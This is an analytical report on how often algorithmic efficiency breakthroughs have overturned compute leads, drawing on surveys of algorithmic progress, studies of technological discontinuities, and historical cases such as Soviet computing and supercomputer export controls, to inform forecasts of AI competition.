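# How often algorithmic shortcuts overturn compute advantages, and what that means for forecasting AI competition

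## What counts as a shortcut that overturns a compute lead

Companies and countries that build artificial intelligence compete partly on how much calculation, or compute, they can afford. A compute lead is the ratio of one competitor's compute to another's, so a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips faces a lead of roughly ten to one. Occasionally a laboratory in that position announces a breakthrough, usually a new algorithm or design that it says gives the same results with far less compute. An analyst in a ministry or an investment firm then has to judge how likely the smaller laboratory is to match or pass the larger one.

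Compute gaps of this size exist. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center (*Our latest work*).

A shortcut overturns a compute lead when it puts the competitor with less compute ahead at the frontier, meaning ahead of the most capable systems that exist at the time, for long enough to matter. Narrowing the gap may be commercially or militarily important too, but it happens far more easily, and "they closed the gap" can describe either outcome. The two need separate base rates. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. If the leader stayed in front after ninety-nine of a hundred comparable announcements, the next one starts with a low probability of overturning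 the lead, however clever the algorithm.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a benchmark. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Performing that many operations in a year would take more than 300 H100s running at full speed.

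Developers use compute for training and inference. During training, a system adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to fit a large body of data. During inference, the trained system answers questions and does tasks. *GATE* describes training as a fixed cost, because once the weights exist, the developer can copy them any number of times. Inference costs recur with every use.

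Training compute and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. *GATE* puts the tradeoff at ten to a hundred times more inference compute for every tenfold saving in training compute, and it holds only over a few factors of ten. So a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's training compute might match the rival's test score by letting its model work much longer on each question. But it would then need a great many chips to serve its customers, which is a problem if it is already short of chips. An analyst who hears of a tenfold saving should therefore ask whether it applies to training or inference. From here on, "compute" means training compute unless inference is specified.

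A shortcut here is a new algorithm, architecture or training method that reaches a given result with much less compute. A neural network's architecture is the pattern in which its parts pass information to one another. The transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017, displaced an older one called the LSTM and is now used in most language models.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, should be treated separately from algorithmic shortcuts. It can save a follower a great deal of compute, but the stronger model has to exist already, so a follower who relies on distillation acquires a capability that somebody else reached first. Pilz and colleagues discuss other ways to acquire an existing capability, such as the public release or theft of a model's parameters. If a follower then passes the leader by adding its own improvements, the analyst should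 measure those improvements.

### Measuring a shortcut

The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives an example in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. If a developer needs three times as much compute to reach a given level of performance with algorithm A as with algorithm A′, then A′ has a threefold gain over A.

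That number need not be the same for small and large training runs. Write C for the compute that a developer spends on the new method, and m(C) for the multiple of C that the old method would need to match the result. The developer's effective compute is then

E = m(C) × C

which is the amount of old-method compute that would have done the same job. A laboratory that spends 1 unit on a method with a fivefold gain has 5 units of effective compute. The follower overturns the lead when its E exceeds the leader's.

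*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the function slightly differently. Its f(C) is the factor by which the new method reduces compute, where C is the compute spent on the *old* method. The two definitions are equivalent, but the exponents differ. For example, m(C) = C^0.2 in the notation used here corresponds to an f(C) that grows as C^(1/6).

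An algorithmic gain is scale-invariant if it stays the same at every size of training run, and scale-dependent if it changes with size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on a common scale, offers a way to picture the difference. When capability is plotted against the logarithm of training compute, models fall roughly on a line. A scale-invariant improvement raises the whole line by the same amount, while a scale-dependent one can tilt it, so that models trained with more compute gain more. Forethought gives the hypothetical example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

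The size of a gain depends on which old method it is measured against, and whoever announces the gain can choose a flattering baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each input, trained with more compute every year. The gain from the same series grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM but stays at twofold against an ordinary modern transformer. To judge who leads, the right baseline is the method the leader uses now. A hundredfold gain over a method the leader abandoned years ago may give no advantage over the leader's current one.

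The other difficulty arises when the old method stops improving at some level, however much compute its users add. If a new method passes that level, its gain is undefined, because no amount of compute would let the old method match it. Such a new method would be the most serious threat a leader could face, and whether the leader kept its lead would depend on how quickly it could copy the method.

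### Four cases with a tenfold lead

Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1. Before any shortcut, their effective compute is also 10 and 1. The table shows how four kinds of shortcut change it.

| Shortcut | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Leader to follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold gain, shared by both | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 |
| Fivefold gain, follower only | 10 | 5 | 2 to 1 |
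| Twentyfold gain, follower only | 10 | 20 | 1 to 2 |
| The same twentyfold gain, after the leader copies it | 200 | 20 | 10 to 1 |
| Gain of m(C) = C^0.2, shared by both | about 16 | 1 | about 16 to 1 |

The most common case in a field that publishes its methods is a gain that both sides share. If both do five times better, the follower makes real progress, because it can now build what only the leader could build before. But the leader has improved by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change.

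When the follower keeps the fivefold gain to itself, the lead shrinks from tenfold to twofold, so the follower is still behind. Journalists would probably describe this as catching up, and the two systems might be hard to tell apart on many tests.

Only the private twentyfold gain puts the follower ahead, and only until the leader adopts the method. The leader then has 200 units to the follower's 20, which restores the old ratio. The leader may not need to copy the method to catch up. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable AI models have grown 4.1-fold a year. If the leader's compute grew at that rate while the follower's stayed fixed, the leader would close the twofold gap in about six months with its old methods.

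In the last case the gain depends on scale. With m(C) = C^0.2, effective compute is C × C^0.2, or C^1.2, which is about 16 for the leader (10^1.2) and 1 for the follower. On the *Rosetta Stone* picture, this is a line 20% steeper than the old one. The breakthrough widens the lead from 10 times to about 16 times when both sides use it, even if the follower invented it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their experiments that past progress in language models has mostly been of this kind and has favored developers with more compute.

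*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sketches an extreme case in which better algorithms widen a lead in compute. It criticizes the usual assumption that capability is algorithmic quality times training compute. In its alternative, better algorithms raise capability proportionally only while there is enough compute to exploit them, and capability cannot exceed the square of compute. Once algorithms were good enough, a tenfold lead in compute would become a hundredfold lead in capability, and further algorithmic ideas would not help the follower until it got more chips. The sketch illustrates a mechanism, and nobody has shown that AI development follows it. It marks one end of the range of possible effects, and the usual assumption, under which better algorithms multiply everyone's capability equally, falls somewhere in the middle.

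Other gains fade with scale. If m(C) were proportional to C^−0.2, a shared method would shrink the tenfold lead to about 6.3. No shared method can overturn the lead as long as m(C) × C rises with C, meaning that a larger run still beats a smaller one under the new method, because whoever has more C then has more E. A breakthrough can therefore put a follower ahead only if the follower neither publishes it nor lets it leak.

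### Three conditions

A shortcut therefore has to meet three conditions before it overturns a compute lead:

1. The gain holds at frontier scale.
2. The gain exceeds the compute lead.
3. The leader cannot adopt it before it matters.

The size of the gain should be measured as m(C) at the compute the follower will spend on its largest run. The announced number often comes from a much smaller experiment and can be too low or too high. A method may look unremarkable in small runs and become valuable in large ones, as the transformer did. Conversely, Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps at small amounts of compute and hurts at large ones. A small laboratory may be unable to tell which kind of method it has, because it cannot afford the large run needed to find out.

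The size of a compute lead is uncertain because counting chips gives only the ratio of raw compute, and the leader may have private methods of its own. If these are worth a factor of three, a leader with 10 units of raw compute has 30 units of effective compute, and a follower whose twentyfold gain turns 1 unit into 20 is still behind. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. They expect large investors, who can pay for the best researchers, to make many of these private advances. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with modest budgets catch up with the frontier, also acknowledges that secrecy at the leading companies could slow the process considerably. Followers can keep their breakthroughs secret too, but the leader probably has more of them to protect.

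Whether the leader can adopt the method in time depends partly on how it spreads, which Pilz and colleagues say can happen through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies. Rediscovery deserves more weight than it usually gets. If the gain grows with scale, a laboratory with more compute will see a larger effect in its own experiments, even with a poor implementation. Forethought illustrates this by imagining that nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. A badly built transformer might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, and either gain would be hard to overlook.

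"Before it matters" is necessarily the vaguest phrase in the list, because how long a lead must last to matter depends on the prize. In a market where customers switch easily, a lead of a few months may have no lasting effect. In what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, a slight edge can bring outsized rewards; their examples include algorithmic trading, where a marginal gain in speed is enough. An analyst should set the required period before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, they can too easily count any brief appearance at the top of a ranking as an overturn, or dismiss a real overturn because it eventually ended.

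### Falling prices and changes of leader

In most announcements that worry analysts, a developer claims to have matched a famous model for a fraction of the cost. Pilz and colleagues distinguish between two effects of rising efficiency, and whether such a claim is evidence of a change in who leads depends on that distinction.

The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance over time, including for the largest investors. The paper's illustration has a large investor, a medium one and an individual with a small budget, none of whom can yet reach some capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the medium one, and finally the individual. By then, the large investor is well beyond it. Capabilities can therefore spread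 through a long series of cheap imitations while the same developer stays in the lead.

The access effect is large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. For language models, the best recent figure is for the price of inference (using a model) rather than training. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that the cost falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

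If the cost of running an existing capability falls 13-fold a year, a tenfold cost disadvantage disappears in about eleven months without any special effort. So a laboratory that offers last year's best performance at a tenth of last year's price has roughly kept pace with the field. To beat the trend on a new capability, a laboratory must cut costs even faster. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a capability that nobody else offers, until competition removes it. If they are right, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better algorithms.

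The 13-fold figure should not go into the formula for effective compute, because it reflects cheaper chips and stiffer competition as well as better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which attributes the decline to the same mixture of causes, puts it at five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline in *The Price of Intelligence*, using an index of more than 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved annually. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more text for every answer. These results are compatible with Roodman and Bye's, since they track the cheapest way to reach a fixed test score, while Zhu tracks prices across the market. A reported decline in cost is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was priced.

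There is one respectable argument that the access effect can shrink a lead even when everyone shares every gain, because a constant ratio of effective compute need not mean a constant gap in usefulness. Pilz and colleagues point to tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then extra compute has barely improved the leader's results while others caught up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* goes further and predicts that developers with less compute will catch up in the long run as long as some shared progress continues.

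Both arguments may well be right about particular tasks. But if capability keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold lead is worth the same number of points at every stage, and nobody catches up. Where a task has a ceiling, the follower catches up with the leader, which makes the compute lead irrelevant for that task but doesn't put the follower ahead. An analyst who cares about one capability, such as finding flaws in software, should watch the access effect closely, because the capability will spread whoever leads. An analyst who wants to know who leads should look for a system from the follower that does something no other system could do at that date.

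### The choice of denominator

The definition of "overturn" determines the numerator of the base rate, but the rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 25 years researchers made 500 public claims of a dramatic shortcut, that these claims concerned 50 technologies, and that one of those technologies overturned a compute lead. The base rate could then be correctly given as 0.2% per claim, 2% per technology or 4% per year.

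The rates per claim, per technology and per year answer different questions. Someone reading one press release needs the rate per claim. Someone deciding whether to fund a line of research needs something closer to the rate per technology. A government planning export controls on chips for the next five years needs the rate per year, because it cares whether any claim comes true, not which one. Applying the 4% to a single press release would overstate the chance that its claim comes true twentyfold.

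The choice also affects forecasts. In this example, at 20 claims a year, a 0.2% chance per claim is equivalent to about a 4% chance per year. Claims could rise to 80 a year because the field has grown or because AI systems do more of the research. If every claim keeps its 0.2% chance, the probability of at least one overturn in a year rises to about 15%. If the additional claims are mostly noise, it stays near 4% and the rate per claim drops. The historical count is consistent with both possibilities, so an analyst has to argue for one of them.

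The same problem has arisen in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated the chance of AGI from the record of failures up to 2020, which required defining a trial. With each calendar year as a trial, the central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4%. Using the same historical record but defining trials by researcher-years or the compute used in AI development raised the estimate by a factor of two to four.

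Claims are the least stable denominator because nobody keeps a complete list of them. People remember the dramatic announcements and forget the hundreds that came to nothing, which raises the apparent success rate. Some real advances lower it because they stay secret or arrive without a dramatic claim. Technologies are easier to list but harder to separate, because a dozen variants of one architecture might count as a dozen cases or as one. Years are easy to list and separate, but counting by year gives a year with three researchers in the field the same weight as a year with thirty thousand. Whichever unit is used, a case belongs in the reference class only if somebody had a compute lead to lose. A large efficiency gain in a field where no competitor was ahead is evidence of how big gains can be, but not of how often they change which competitor leads.

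## How often algorithms and technologies have made large jumps

In 2010 the US president's council of science advisers wrote that, in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Its evidence came from one class of mathematical software, linear solvers. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) objected that nobody knew whether linear solvers were typical, and they collected the histories of more than a hundred computing problems.

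Surveys of this kind are the best available evidence on how often large improvements happen. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs a large improvement to overturn the lead, though the improvement is not enough by itself.

### Progress in 113 algorithm families

An algorithm family is the set of algorithms that solve the same problem. Merge sort and bubble sort, for example, are in the same family because both put a list in order. Sherry and Thompson chose families from textbooks. They identified 11 subfields from the courses at 20 leading universities, then took one widely used textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. The 57 textbooks yielded 113 families, whose histories they traced through more than 1,137 research papers. Nobody chose a family because its progress looked abrupt, though textbook authors may favor problems with a satisfying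 history of progress.

The measure of improvement is asymptotic complexity, which describes how the number of steps grows with the input size, n, in the worst case. Constant factors and smaller terms drop out, so an algorithm that takes 0.5(n² + n) steps counts as n².

The maximum subarray problem, which has uses in genetics, is to find the run of neighboring entries with the largest sum in a list of n numbers, some of them negative. The obvious method tries every possible start and end and adds up the numbers in between, which takes about n³ steps. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 and soon got this down to n². Michael Shamos then reached n log n, and in 1982 Kadane found a method that takes about n steps. For a list of a million numbers, Grenander's improvement cuts the count from 10¹⁸ steps to 10¹², and Kadane's method cuts it to 10⁶, a roughly trillionfold reduction in five years.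 The step count has not improved since, because any method has to read the whole list.

Just under half of algorithm families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average because somebody replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. The number of steps in an exponential algorithm multiplies with every item added to the input, so a problem with 100 items is often out of reach even for a modern computer. For an input of n items, a polynomial algorithm needs only some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³.

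Whether algorithms outpaced hardware depends on the size of the problem. The comparison below uses SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed, to measure hardware progress, and covers the 110 algorithm families whose early and late algorithms are comparable.

| Size of problem (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family's improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
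| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

The shares rise with problem size because going from n³ steps to n saves a factor of n², which is a million for a thousand items and 10¹⁸ for a billion. These gains are scale-dependent, but the scale here is the size of the problem rather than the size of the training run.

As in AI training, such a gain can make a hardware lead worth more when both sides have the faster algorithm. A laboratory with ten times its rival's computing power can handle an input about 2.2 times as long in the same time with an n³ algorithm, and ten times as long with an algorithm that takes n steps. If only the weaker side had the faster algorithm, even a millionfold lead in hardware would not be enough for its rival to catch up on a list of a million numbers. Sherry and Thompson worked from textbooks and papers, so their survey can include only algorithms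 that became public.

An algorithm with a better growth rate can have a constant factor large enough to cancel the gain in practice. Nobody uses some of the theoretically fastest methods for multiplying matrices for this reason. To see how common the problem is, the two researchers reconstructed the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. The improvements were nearly the same with the constants included as without them. The researchers caution that the problem may be worse in the families they could not reconstruct.

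The gains came in rare, large steps. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson also estimated the yearly chance that a family would move from one complexity class to another. They divided the number of families that moved in a given year by the number that could have moved, and averaged the results over 1940 to 2019. The chance was 1.55% for moving from n³ to n² and 0.5% for moving from n² to n. If those chances were constant, they would come to about 14% and 5% over a decade.

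*A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) reports that the share of existing algorithm families that improved fell from 33% in the 1970s to 7% in the 2010s, probably because many could not be improved much further. Liu compared the best known algorithm in each family with the theoretical minimum, which in some cases relied on widely believed conjectures. He found that 64% were already optimal up to a constant factor and another 15% were close. Only 4 of the 113 families had room for an exponential improvement. Nobody has established a comparable minimum for training AI systems, so this slowdown is of little use for forecasting AI progress.

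Two later surveys extend the work to other kinds of gain, using nearly the same list of problems. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, found that the memory needed had never fallen for nearly 80% of 118 families. For the rest, memory use on large problems improved faster than the access speed of memory chips.

*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examines algorithms that accept a small error in exchange for speed. These algorithms are closer to AI than exact ones are, since neural networks also give approximate answers. The Traveling Salesman Problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route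 at most 1.5 times the shortest. But only about a fifth of the 118 problems studied benefited from approximation, and the gains were nearly always either negligible or enormous.

These surveys all found no gain on many problems and huge gains on a few, but their agreement is less independent than it looks because they share a list of problems. They also leave out most of what AI developers do. Sherry and Thompson included only exactly stated problems with guaranteed correct answers, which excludes tasks such as writing useful software.

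### Ten jumps worth more than a century

For technology in general, the usual reference is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020 to judge whether AI might progress abruptly. It measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a technology that had been gaining 2 units a year goes from 600 units to 800 in five years because of a new development. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so it counts as a jump of 95 years.

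AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Of these, 14 were both "large", meaning at least 100 years, and "robust", meaning that a researcher judged them to depart clearly from a well-formed trend. The second condition is there because a noisy or sparse record will produce apparent jumps by chance. The 14 jumps occurred in 12 of the trends (32%) and came from ten events, because one event can move several trends.

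*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten large jumps. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT by weight to about twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The list also includes the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first intercontinental ballistic missile in 1957, a ceramic that became superconducting at a far higher temperature than earlier materials, an Egyptian pyramid, and the George Washington Bridge.

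Some of these jumps were foreseeable. The first airplane to cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, flew about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly that far. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 airplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The missile's jump had a similar cause, since a rocket has to be moving very fast to coast across an ocean. The jumps would have surprised a forecaster who watched only the crossing record, but tracking the range of airplanes and rockets might have given some warning.

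Other jumps were of doubtful use. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, lost money for years. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. These cases seem to fit a wider pattern. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in product features such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 in all other trends. In the six trends that track how well a product does its main job, AI Impacts counted two jumps, neither of them large. Six trends is a small sample, but they measure overall performance, which a shortcut must improve to overturn a compute advantage at the frontier.

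The investigation included two AI trends, image classification and chess. In 2012, the image classifier AlexNet, which many researchers regard as the start of modern deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in a very short record of earlier results. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

This is weaker evidence against sudden overturns than it appears, because the amount of progress made in a year varies greatly between fields. In ships, a fivefold increase in size equaled about 400 years of progress. If algorithmic efficiency in AI tripled every year, a fivefold gain would equal about a year and a half of progress. A tenfold gain, which would cancel a tenfold compute lead, would equal about two years, well below the ten-year threshold. To reach that threshold, a new method would have to be almost 60,000 times as efficient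 as the old one. So a follower could erase a typical compute lead with a gain too small to count as a jump by this measure.

### Small parts and whole systems

Smaller steps are common even in hardware. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million catalog records of electronic components to track the best available products in 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted any rise of more than about 26% between successive observations as a substantial advance. Of the episodes of substantial advance, 77.8% lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with such an advance, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the improvement on average, though choosing windows this way raises that figure.

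Processor speed as a whole nevertheless rose smoothly over the decades in Sherry and Thompson's comparison. The two findings are compatible if many separate steps average out. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this argument about AI. When several lines of work can substitute for one another, overall progress is roughly the sum of their contributions, and a jump in one of them often doesn't produce a jump in the total. The paper therefore uses Grace's results as a base rate for AI and considers large jumps unlikely, but it allows that a large enough paradigm change could make this base rate irrelevant.

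The averaging argument seems right for a change to one component of an AI system, but it is weaker for a method that replaces most components at once. The historical evidence for it is also mixed, since Grace notes that trends in basic physics, which presumably depend on fewer parts, were not especially prone to jumps.

### Selection and the 32% figure

AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. The researchers then chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and for which they could find data. Because of this selection, their results don't show that a third of all technologies make a jump equal to a century of progress.

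A set of trends chosen this way can greatly overstate how common jumps are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trends contain a large, robust jump. If a search finds 12 of those 20 and 26 trends without one, 32% of its sample will have jumped, when the true share is 2%. AI Impacts therefore describes its figures as a loose upper bound.

It is hard to say how far the true share is below 32%, because that depends on how good the researchers were at finding jumps. Grace remarks that many suggested jumps turned out not to be jumps, while others appeared where nobody was looking for them. If the search was only slightly better than picking trends at random, the true share might not be far below 32%. The researchers also covered some trends for only short periods, so they may have missed jumps.

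Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere read mostly the Wikipedia articles and judged that 19 of the technologies had made a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Of the jumps and possible jumps, 12 were "big", including those in aviation, printing, radar and transistors. That is 24% of the list, which is surprisingly high compared with AI Impacts' view that the default chance of any particular large jump is "quite low".

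Part of the difference comes from the standard for counting a jump. Sempere guessed that only a third of the 12 would pass the test for large, robust jumps, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. For example, Sempere counts printing as a big jump, but Grace does not treat the fall in book prices after the printing press as robust, because prices had dropped about as sharply not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. Sempere also conceded that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them.

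AI Impacts replied that the discount to one third may be slightly too harsh. It had already studied eight of the 50 technologies, and it had found large, robust jumps in three of the seven that Sempere rated as big jumps. But it also pointed out that many entries on the list, such as robotics, are broad categories that contain dozens of technologies. A broad category has many chances to produce at least one jump, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower. Sempere checked this by splitting the list and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries. That result counts against the objection, although it is based on only 12 big jumps.

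AI as a whole is a broad category. According to the reply, even if the higher figure applies to AI, many of the jumps it covers, such as one in diagnosing cancer, may not matter. An analyst who wants to know whether a follower will take the lead at the frontier should therefore start with an estimate well below 24%.

### Conversion to a yearly rate

A share of trends that ever jumped is of little use to somebody planning for the next ten years. AI Impacts also gives an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or 0.1%. The chance of at least one such jump in T years is then

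P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^T

which comes to about 1% for ten years.

The calculation assumes that the chance of a jump is the same every year. Most of the jumps happened after 1800, partly because progress was faster and partly because the records are better, so a rate averaged over a long history may be too low for the present. But Grace saw no obvious rise in the rate since 1800, and the choice of trends makes the figure too high.

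It also assumes that only one trend matters. If a jump in any of 20 independent trends would matter, the chance of at least one jump in ten years rises to about 18%.

The result also depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then took the mean. Suppose one trend has one jump in 200 years of data and another has none in 4,800. Their rates are 0.5% and zero a year, with a mean of 0.25%, but pooling the years gives one jump in 5,000, or 0.02%. The pooled rate in the real data is also about 0.02%, mainly because a few trends include thousands of poorly recorded years. The mean of 0.1% is probably the better guide to modern technology, but it gives trends with short records as much weight as those with long ones.

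Sempere reached 0.1% by a different route. Excluding printing, the technologies with big jumps took an average of 88 years to jump, counted from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. This suggests about a 1% chance per year for a technology that will jump at some point. Multiplying by a rounded 10% chance that a technology is of this kind gives 0.1%. The agreement is weak evidence, since it depends on the guess that a third of the big jumps would pass the stricter test. With all 12 included, the same method gives nearly 0.3%. For AI, Sempere raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, which implies 0.6% a year, and admitted that this adjustment was a matter of judgment.

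### Jumps and changes of leader

The surveys record when the best known result improved and by how much, but not who had the larger computer or budget beforehand, so none of these rates is the probability that a compute lead will be overturned. Kadane's algorithm, for example, let everyone who read about it solve a problem with far less computation, and that improvement would look the same in the data if the best-equipped laboratory had found it.

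Some jumps came from the side with more resources. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and Grace lists this investment among the possible reasons for the jump. A count of jumps therefore includes some that extended or created a lead. It also omits cases where the lead changed without a large jump. If two developers have nearly equal compute, a 30% gain that one of them keeps private can change who is ahead, but it would be too small to include in a survey of jumps equal to a century of past progress. Estimating how often the weaker side wins requires cases with two identifiable rivals, a known gap in resources, and a record of who led afterward.

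## Computing cases in which a better method met a bigger machine

Seven well-known episodes in computing offer some evidence on how often the side with less computing power wins. In most of them, one side had, or claimed to have, much more hardware, and the other had a method that needed much less. The better method often outperformed the bigger machine, but cases in which the machine's owner also lost its position are much harder to find.

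### Soviet algorithms on slow machines

The Soviet Union spent decades trying to make up for weak hardware with good mathematics and unusual designs. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more in internal memory and over ten in high-performance magnetic storage. The first American commercial supercomputer, the Cray-1, was delivered to a customer in 1976, and by 1985 the Soviets still had nothing in its class.

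Soviet factories could not make fast chips reliably, so engineers tried to get speed by combining many slow ones. Their most powerful computer in series production, the ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, performed 94 million floating-point operations a second (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). The Cray-1 had a peak of 160 million. Around 1990, the best Soviet prototype reached 1 billion and the Cray C-90 reached 16 billion.

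Soviet users also put great effort into models and algorithms that suited slow machines. The Russian members of a joint American and Russian group of specialists considered this effort very successful for high-priority applications, but the group's paper concludes that the industry as a whole did not keep up with the West (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994, *High-Performance Computing*).

A good algorithm rarely closes a gap in computing power for long, because the side with the faster machine can use it too. In 1979 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan published the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, a large class of planning problems. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar, at AT&T's Bell Laboratories in the United States, published a far more practical one.

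Secret Soviet methods are harder to judge and may have been more valuable than Western specialists knew. Goodman and colleagues thought comparing the two countries' military algorithms would be extremely difficult. After the Cold War, the joint group proposed that Russian scientists adapt their methods to Western parallel computers and gradually receive such computers in return. The West, which already had the better hardware, would then have gained the methods too.

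The Soviet case is not a clean test of skill against hardware, because the secrecy, production quotas and poor coordination that the CIA partly blamed for the lag hurt software as well. The agency estimated that the Soviets were five to ten years behind in large multiuser and real-time software. The hardware gap also outlasted the Soviet Union. In 2013, Sergei Abramov of the Russian Academy of Sciences told The Moscow Times that Russia was five and a half years behind the United States in supercomputing (*Supercomputing Gap Seen as Threat to Economy*).

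### Supercomputer export controls and clusters

From 1984 the United States and Japan jointly restricted exports of supercomputers. They later defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in early 1994 they set the threshold at 1,500 MTOPS.

India found one way around the restrictions. Its weather bureau had received a Cray in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers then linked 64 commercial microprocessors to build the Param 8600, which had a peak speed of 1.5 billion floating-point operations a second in 1992. The Cray C-90 was still about eleven times as fast.

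Combining cheap processors was an effective shortcut, but American companies used it too. Workstation makers began selling multiprocessor machines, whose performance rose about a hundredfold in three years. Goodman and colleagues concluded that foreign engineers could no longer get ahead merely by combining processors. They estimated that by mid-1995, governments had no realistic way to control computers below 4,000–5,000 MTOPS. Such computers were small, easy to upgrade and sold through dealers, and they outperformed most if not all non-Western projects. A 16-processor Cray C-90, at about 21,000 MTOPS, still had four to five times the performance of these computers.

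Clusters, which are ordinary computers linked by a network, later became the best-known way around the controls. In 1995, their networks were 10 to 100 times worse than a supercomputer's internal connections in both capacity and delay. Clusters therefore did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but could not compete on weather prediction, where the processors must constantly exchange data.

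*Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while exporters to countries such as Russia and China needed a license only above 28,000 MTOPS. GAO therefore called the controls ineffective. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that the expertise to build clusters existed worldwide, though clusters were harder to run than to build. A year earlier, the U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999) noted that nobody had yet shown how much time and money it would take to adapt major defense programs to linked processors.

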